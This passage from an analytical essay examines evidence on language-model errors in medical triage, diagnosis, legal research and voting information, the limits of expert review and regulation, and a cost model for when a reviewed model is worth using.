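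Developers can also reward calibration directly, which may offset the way ordinary grading encourages guessing. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) has a model answer each training question several times. The training rewards correct answers for agreeing with one another and incorrect answers for disagreeing. After this training, disagreement between repeated answers should be a better warning of error.

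Google's Gemini 4 models have low hallucination rates on *AA-Omniscience*, which shows that a current model can abstain on most factual questions it can't answer. But that test has only factual questions, and a model that abstains when asked for an obscure date may still answer confidently when asked about a patient with an unusual complication.

In the invented example of 100,000 prompts, if the model abstained on four-fifths of the unanticipated prompts it would otherwise get wrong, its total errors would fall from 1,475 to 675. If it abstained on only a fifth of them, 1,275 errors would remain. Someone would again have to grade its answers to a sample of unanticipated prompts to find out which abstention rate is closer to the truth.

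## Reliance in medicine, law and other high-stakes uses

People can tolerate many wrong answers if they notice them in time. Smith's January 2026 Mind Matters article mentions a delivery company's chatbot that swore at a customer. It also mentions one from the coding company Cursor that logged customers out and called this "expected behavior" under a new policy. The delivery customer knew at once that something was wrong. Cursor's customers couldn't tell from the reply whether the policy was real, but being logged out did them little harm.

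A use is high-stakes when errors can do serious harm and people are unlikely to notice them or unable to undo them. Someone with failing lungs who follows advice to wait until tomorrow to seek care may discover the mistake too late. Smith concludes that anyone who wants trustworthy medical, legal or financial advice should not rely on language models. The best evidence on whether he is right comes from medicine, where researchers have tested models both alone and with the people who would use them.

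### ChatGPT Health and the triage test

On January 7, 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which can draw on a user's medical records and fitness apps. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), more than 230 million people a week were already asking ChatGPT about health and wellness. Over two years, more than 260 physicians had given feedback on the models' replies more than 600,000 times, in 30 areas of focus. The physicians helped shape how urgently the model tells people to see a clinician.

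Becker's reports in *The health system-affiliated physicians advising OpenAI* that many of the physicians who corrected the model also worked on HealthBench, the test OpenAI uses to evaluate it. If they overlooked a kind of case when correcting the model, it could be missing from the test too.

OpenAI says that ChatGPT Health is not intended for diagnosis or treatment, but people will still ask it whether a symptom can wait. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) therefore tested it on triage, deciding how soon a patient needs care, in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory results. They also varied the patient's race and sex, whether something made care hard to reach, and whether a friend or relative had commented on the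 symptoms, which produced 960 replies in total.

Half of the 60 versions had a single right answer:

| Right advice | Versions | Replies | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home and monitor | 8 | 128 | 35.2% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93.0% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 76.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48.4% |

In 51.6% of emergency replies, the model under-triaged the patient, advising them to see a doctor within 24–48 hours. News reports often repeated this figure, but it comes from only two patients. One had an asthma attack that four uses of an inhaler had not relieved. The other had diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The asthma patient accounted for 28 of the 33 mistakes. Without that patient, the rate would be 5 in 32, about 16%. The model made no under-triage mistakes in a separate set of 128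 replies about strokes, severe allergic reactions and other textbook emergencies.

The test shows that ChatGPT Health could miss an emergency, but not how often it does so in actual use. The 16 variations on one asthma patient are a bit like one question reworded 16 times, and the researchers chose the scenarios instead of sampling them from real conversations.

The asthma replies are still worrying. The model identified the patient's slightly raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of poor ventilation but gave it little weight, partly because the patient could still speak in full sentences. Ramaswamy and colleagues think the model recognizes classic emergencies but fails when the danger lies in how the illness is developing. They suggest that its training data may contain too few extreme cases, though outsiders can't check this.

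This failure only partly fits the critics' argument. Physicians had given OpenAI feedback on urgency, so the topic was anticipated, even if nobody had considered this particular patient. That feedback did not make the model reliable across the whole subject.

A friend's or relative's comment on the symptoms also affected borderline cases. The model's advice shifted in 13.3% of replies when the prompt included such a comment and in 3.3% when it didn't. Nearly all the shifted answers stayed within the range the physicians considered acceptable.

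### How the answer format changed the result

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, objected that the test resembled an exam more than a conversation. Its prompt made the model choose one of four letters, told it to use only the information in the message, and barred clarifying questions. They put the 60 basic cases to six leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, changing the patient's wording, the form of the answer, or both:

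| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies under-triaged | Accuracy on all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter | 16.7% | 81.8% |
| Original | Free text | 35.4% | 80.6% |
| As a patient might write it | Free text | 50.0% | 78.7% |
| As a patient might write it | One letter | 20.8% | 84.4% |

The replies are less alarming than the 50% figure, which looks like a confirmation of the original result. For the diabetic patient whose prompt gave only symptoms, the models typically advised checking glucose and ketones immediately, getting medical care the same day, and going to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. The two language models that judged the replies often scored this advice as "within 24–48 hours" because they were told to score the main recommendation and ignore the conditions attached to it.

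About 60% of the free-text replies made urgent care conditional on something the model didn't know, and 37% asked the patient a question. A test that ends after one message can't show what happens when the patient answers. Fraile Navarro and colleagues consider a test with scripted patient answers the most important experiment still to be done.

Physicians also disagree about the asthma case. Ramaswamy and colleagues write that no experienced clinician would delay. But the physician who reviewed a sample of replies for Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not think the emergency department was the only defensible answer. That reviewer rated 20 of the 23 replies as safe. The sample was small and deliberately weighted toward difficult cases.

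In their reply, Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested the models through developer interfaces and never tested ChatGPT Health itself. Each format produced a new answer, so some of the difference may come from changes in the advice and not just from how the judges scored it. Their results make the 51.6% figure unsuitable as a general failure rate, but they don't establish that ChatGPT Health is safe.

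A later study offers a rough comparison for newer models. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (2026) tested three chatbots on questions about breathing problems. In 50 high-risk replies from each, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8%, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%. With so few replies, ChatGPT-5.5's true rate on such questions could plausibly be from 2% to 19%.

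### An inconsistent warning

ChatGPT Health is supposed to display a banner with a crisis line in conversations about suicide. Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested this feature, using 14 versions of seven scenarios, each with 16 variations. The banner appeared for only four of the 14 versions.

In one scenario, a 27-year-old patient had thought about taking pills. The banner appeared in all 16 replies when the prompt contained only the patient's account, but in none of the 16 when it also included normal laboratory results, which had no bearing on the danger. The banner also appeared more reliably for a patient who had not thought of a method than for patients who had.

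This result is harder to dismiss as a matter of format, because the banner either appears or doesn't. It also illustrates why unanticipated prompts are dangerous. OpenAI had certainly considered the subject, but a detail that a clinician would ignore switched the safeguard off.

### Members of the public using a model

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) used a randomized trial to test whether models help people make medical decisions. They recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each up to two of ten hypothetical scenarios. Participants had to choose what kind of care they needed, from self-care to an ambulance, and name the conditions that explained their choice. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. Others used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National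 Health Service's.

Working alone from the full scenario, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. Participants who used the models named one less than 34.5% of the time, significantly less often than the group without them. Participants who used the models chose the right kind of care less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the other group. The models alone chose it only 56.3% of the time.

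The transcripts show where the right answers were lost:

| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Mentioned in a conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| In the participant's final answer | Below 34.5% | Below 34.5% | Below 34.5% |

The first drop came partly from missing information. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important details, and only seven of those participants supplied more later. The second drop was at least as large, and participants ignoring good advice doesn't fully explain it. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of those were correct, so people without medical training had to pick the right condition from mostly wrong suggestions.

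The models were also inconsistent. Two participants described a brain hemorrhage in very similar words. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

These results complicate the critics' argument. The researchers wrote the ten scenarios themselves, so the models could not have memorized them. Given the whole text, the models still nearly always recognized a relevant condition, which shows transfer to new cases. They did much worse when the same facts arrived in pieces from someone who didn't know which ones mattered. Scores on exam questions about the same conditions did not predict this drop. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while the people using it scored below 20%.

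Tests in which a language model played the patient didn't predict the problem either. The simulated patients identified relevant conditions 60.7% of the time, far more often than real participants did, and their scores on individual scenarios were unrelated to the real participants' scores.

The trial ran from August to October 2024, and companies have since replaced all three models with much stronger ones. A model that asked better questions might avoid much of the first loss. Bean and colleagues leave open whether stronger models would help real users or only widen the gap between what a model can do alone and what people get from it.

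### Very hard cases in the Microsoft study

A study Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026 reports much more favorable results. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that its system, MAI-DxO, correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases, compared with 36% for physicians who could consult references. On more typical emergency cases, the system was right 80% of the time and physicians 47%.

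MAI-DxO starts with limited information and has a language model play a panel of physicians who propose diagnoses and challenge one another. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) explains that the system first decides what to ask about the patient's history and examination, then chooses tests, and revises its hypotheses as the results come in. A Korean news report by 박 (2026), *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, adds that the 304 cases were all hard ones from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and that physicians without references solved only 22%. The system's estimated costs were a third to a half as high.

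This is strong evidence that models can handle cases their trainers did not prepare them for, since the journal publishes such cases because they are unusual. Some of them may have been in the models' training text, because the journal also publishes the answers. That is less likely for the emergency cases, which came from MIMIC-IV-ED, a hospital dataset that researchers must apply to access.

The comparison with physicians needs more caution. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) points out that the physicians were general practitioners and general internists, whereas specialists or a team would usually handle the hard cases. It also says that much of the system's ability came from the underlying models, that Microsoft's panel method added to it, and that OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 worked best. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) stresses that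 the study was a simulation and did not establish what would happen to patients. Microsoft is now working with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston on a study with real patients.

Researchers from that hospital and Harvard Medical School had already run a test closer to ordinary practice. They gave an OpenAI reasoning model records from actual emergency patients, and it matched and often outperformed doctors, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). For one patient, the model correctly identified a history of lupus as the likely cause of heart inflammation. But clinicians had already examined these patients and recorded their findings.

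In the study that Mass General Brigham describes, each of the 21 models failed to produce an adequate list of possible diagnoses at the early stage more than 80% of the time. MAI-DxO's results suggest that a system built to gather information step by step can do much better, although the two studies used different cases and scoring.

### Test cases and patients' own words

The Oxford and Microsoft results are compatible because the user's task differed between the two studies. In the Microsoft simulation, the AI chose the questions and received usable answers, whereas in the Oxford study, members of the public had to decide what to mention and which of the model's suggestions to believe.

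A written test case also has a good deal of medical judgment already built into it. Fraile Navarro and colleagues note that the triage cases are written in the first person but give exact durations, inhaler-use counts and neatly organized histories. Half include vital signs or laboratory values. A real patient might write that their chest has felt funny since the weekend and then spend most of the message on an unrelated worry.

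Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that tidy cases make their test easier than real use, since real users leave things out. Fraile Navarro and colleagues reply that real users can also answer follow-up questions. Another difficulty is that the researchers removed the diabetic patient's blood glucose reading to create the symptoms-only version but kept the same right answer. Someone who knows they have type 1 diabetes would normally have a meter at home, so a short conversation could recover the missing reading.

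The models are less accurate when measurements are missing. On cases with a single right answer, ChatGPT Health's accuracy was 54.6% with symptoms alone and 77.9% with added findings. Most users will have only symptoms to report.

Cases are hard to rewrite in everyday language without changing them. A physician who checked the 60 patient-style versions for Fraile Navarro and colleagues rejected eight because they had altered the facts or the apparent urgency. Two of these had weakened the link in time between the symptoms and the test results. A hospital that wants to know how a chatbot will handle its patients' messages would do better to test it on real ones.

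### Invented cases and legal research

Language models sometimes invent court cases, a serious error that lawyers can easily catch by searching a legal database, but some lawyers don't check. In 2023, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. By November 2025, a public database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed more than 500 court cases around the world in which someone had relied on material that AI made up.

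This count isn't an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepared with AI, and the database includes only fabrications that a court dealt with. More use, worse checking and more suspicious judges would all raise the count. The cases do show that a warning to check the output is a weak safeguard, even for professionals who have a duty to check and an easy way to do it.

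Other legal errors are harder to catch. A model may cite a real decision that doesn't support its claim, or one that a higher court has overturned. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, put more than 200 legal questions to research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which retrieve real documents before they answer. The tools still hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. The researchers counted a real source that didn't support the claim as a hallucination, so checking that a cited source exists would not have caught every error.

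In a legal research test that the benchmarking firm Vals AI published in October 2025, four newer AI products scored 74–78% overall, while lawyers working without AI scored 69%. The lawyers' score shows that relying on a person instead of a model also risks mistakes. But both tests predate the models of late 2026, and both use questions with answers that an expert can grade. Neither covers the decision in Smith's example, whether a particular client should settle or go to trial, which has no answer key.

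### Voting information

A voter who believes a wrong deadline may be unable to correct the mistake later. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven chatbots on practical questions about voting. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (November 2026) reports that 14% of the answers in October were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

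Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it got similar results on the web interface. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

Elections are easy to foresee because their dates are known years in advance. But the details vary from place to place and can change after a model's training ends, so correcting old answers helps little. The companies need the chatbot to consult an official source every time or direct the voter to one. Microsoft's improvement could come from a general fix of this kind or from corrections to the specific questions the nonprofit asked, and only testing the chatbot on new questions could distinguish the two.

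### How well the safeguards work

The usual answer to these risks is to have an expert check the model's work. That can help, as when doctors improved the answers of OpenAI's 2024 models on HealthBench, but it often helps less than expected. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and another in which physicians with a language model diagnosed only slightly better than physicians without one. In both studies, the AI alone did better than the people using it, so the experts apparently often overruled it when it was right.

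Radiologists can defer to AI even when it is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists breast images with assessments that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the assessment was correct and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82% to 46%. Better models may make this worse. Gans, an economist who helped design a chatbot for university courses, points out that people tend to pay less attention as a tool becomes more reliable.

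A reviewer who writes down an answer before seeing the model's can't be swayed by it, but has to do the whole job. The review therefore takes about as much work as not using the model.

Citing sources makes checking faster, provided that someone reads them. The legal tools use retrieval and still make many errors. In the Oxford study, Command R+ searched the web before answering and mentioned a relevant condition slightly more often than the other two models, but its users did no better than users of the other two.

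Narrowing what a chatbot will answer removes many unanticipated prompts. Gans's course assistant relies heavily on the professor's materials and declines questions that seem unrelated to the course. It still makes mistakes, mostly because the materials contain errors or are unclear. Gans also notes that narrowing can go too far, since a chatbot that only ever said the sky is blue would never hallucinate but would be useless. The best error rate is therefore above zero, although it should be much lower for a drug-dosing tool than for a course assistant. Narrowing the scope also depends on the software detecting which questions fall outside it.

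Referring people to a human helps only if one is available. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that about seven in ten health conversations with ChatGPT in the US take place outside normal clinic hours, defined as 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. Someone told to ask their doctor at 2 a.m. has to either wait or go to an emergency department. Unnecessary referrals would also fill appointments that sicker people need if many users followed them. Of the patients who could have stayed at home, ChatGPT Health referred 64.8% to a doctor.

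Monitoring after release can reveal kinds of prompt that nobody anticipated, but it mostly covers what happens inside the chat. If a model tells someone to wait and they end up in intensive care, the transcript may look ordinary. Finding such errors requires hospital records or reports from users. Outside tests help, but they go out of date. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health over three days in January 2026, and OpenAI can change the model at any time. The researchers suggest that regulators may need to require safety evaluations before release, as they do for medical devices.

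### What the EU will require

The European Union's AI Act will require some of this. Providers of high-risk systems must design them to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their use. The Act sets no minimum score. Providers must state the system's accuracy in its instructions, make it as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and monitor it once it is on the market. They must also enable the people who oversee it to stay aware of their tendency to defer to the system.

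An amendment has delayed these duties, which were due to apply in 2026 and 2027 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). They will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses the Act lists, such as emergency patient triage, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

Many of the chatbots discussed above may fall outside the high-risk rules, because those rules depend largely on what the provider intends the system to do. A company that says its chatbot is not for diagnosis can argue that it isn't a medical device, whatever people ask it. The Act's list covers tools that help judges research the law, but not those that help lawyers. It also covers systems meant to influence how people vote, which wouldn't include a chatbot that accidentally gives the wrong voter registration deadline.

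The stated accuracy will cover only the prompts the provider tested, so for prompts nobody anticipated, the duty to keep monitoring probably matters more than the stated accuracy.

### When a reviewed model is worth using

A simple formula gives the cost of relying on a reviewed model. If e is the model's error rate, H the cost of an uncaught error, R the cost of a review and c the share of errors that the review catches, then

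cost per case = R + (1 − c) · e · H

This treats the model itself as free and assumes that the reviewer corrects every error they catch at no extra cost.

Suppose an uncaught error costs $100,000, and a review costs $50 and catches 60% of errors. A human expert who does the work without the model costs $200 and is wrong 1% of the time. The model's error rate is about 1.5%, as in the earlier invented example in which 5% of prompts were unanticipated and the model got 20% of those wrong. If unanticipated prompts rise to 15% of the total, its error rate becomes 0.85 × 0.5% + 0.15 × 20%, or about 3.4%:

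| Who does the work | Cost per case, 5% unanticipated | Cost per case, 15% unanticipated |
|---|---|---|
| Model without review | $1,500 | $3,425 |
| Model with review | $650 | $1,420 |
| Human expert | $1,200 | $1,200 |

The reviewed model is the cheapest option in the first column, but the same model costs more than the expert in the second. The reviewed model and the expert cost the same when about 12% of prompts are unanticipated. An organization that doesn't know whether its own share is 5% or 15% can't tell which option is better, even if the model scores well on familiar questions.

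If an error cost only $1,000, the model without review would be cheapest at the lower error rate, at $15 a case compared with $56 with review and $210 for the expert. With these figures, review saves money only when an error costs more than about $5,600.

Better review can matter more than a better model. A slower check that cost $200 and caught 90% of errors would lower the cost in the second column to about $540. If reviewers began to defer to the model and caught only 20% of its errors, the expert would be cheaper even in the first column, where the reviewed model would cost $1,250.

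Abstention also helps. If, in the second column, the model abstained on four-fifths of the unanticipated prompts it would otherwise get wrong and passed them to the expert, the cost per case would be about $490. The expert might get more of these wrong than usual because they are hard, but even at a 10% error rate, the cost per case would be only about $700.

The expert's 1% is the least certain figure in the second column. It rests on the assumption that unusual cases are no harder for people, but a physician or lawyer may well make more mistakes on them too. If the expert's error rate rose from 1% to 1.3%, the expert would cost $1,500 a case, and the reviewed model would again be the better choice.
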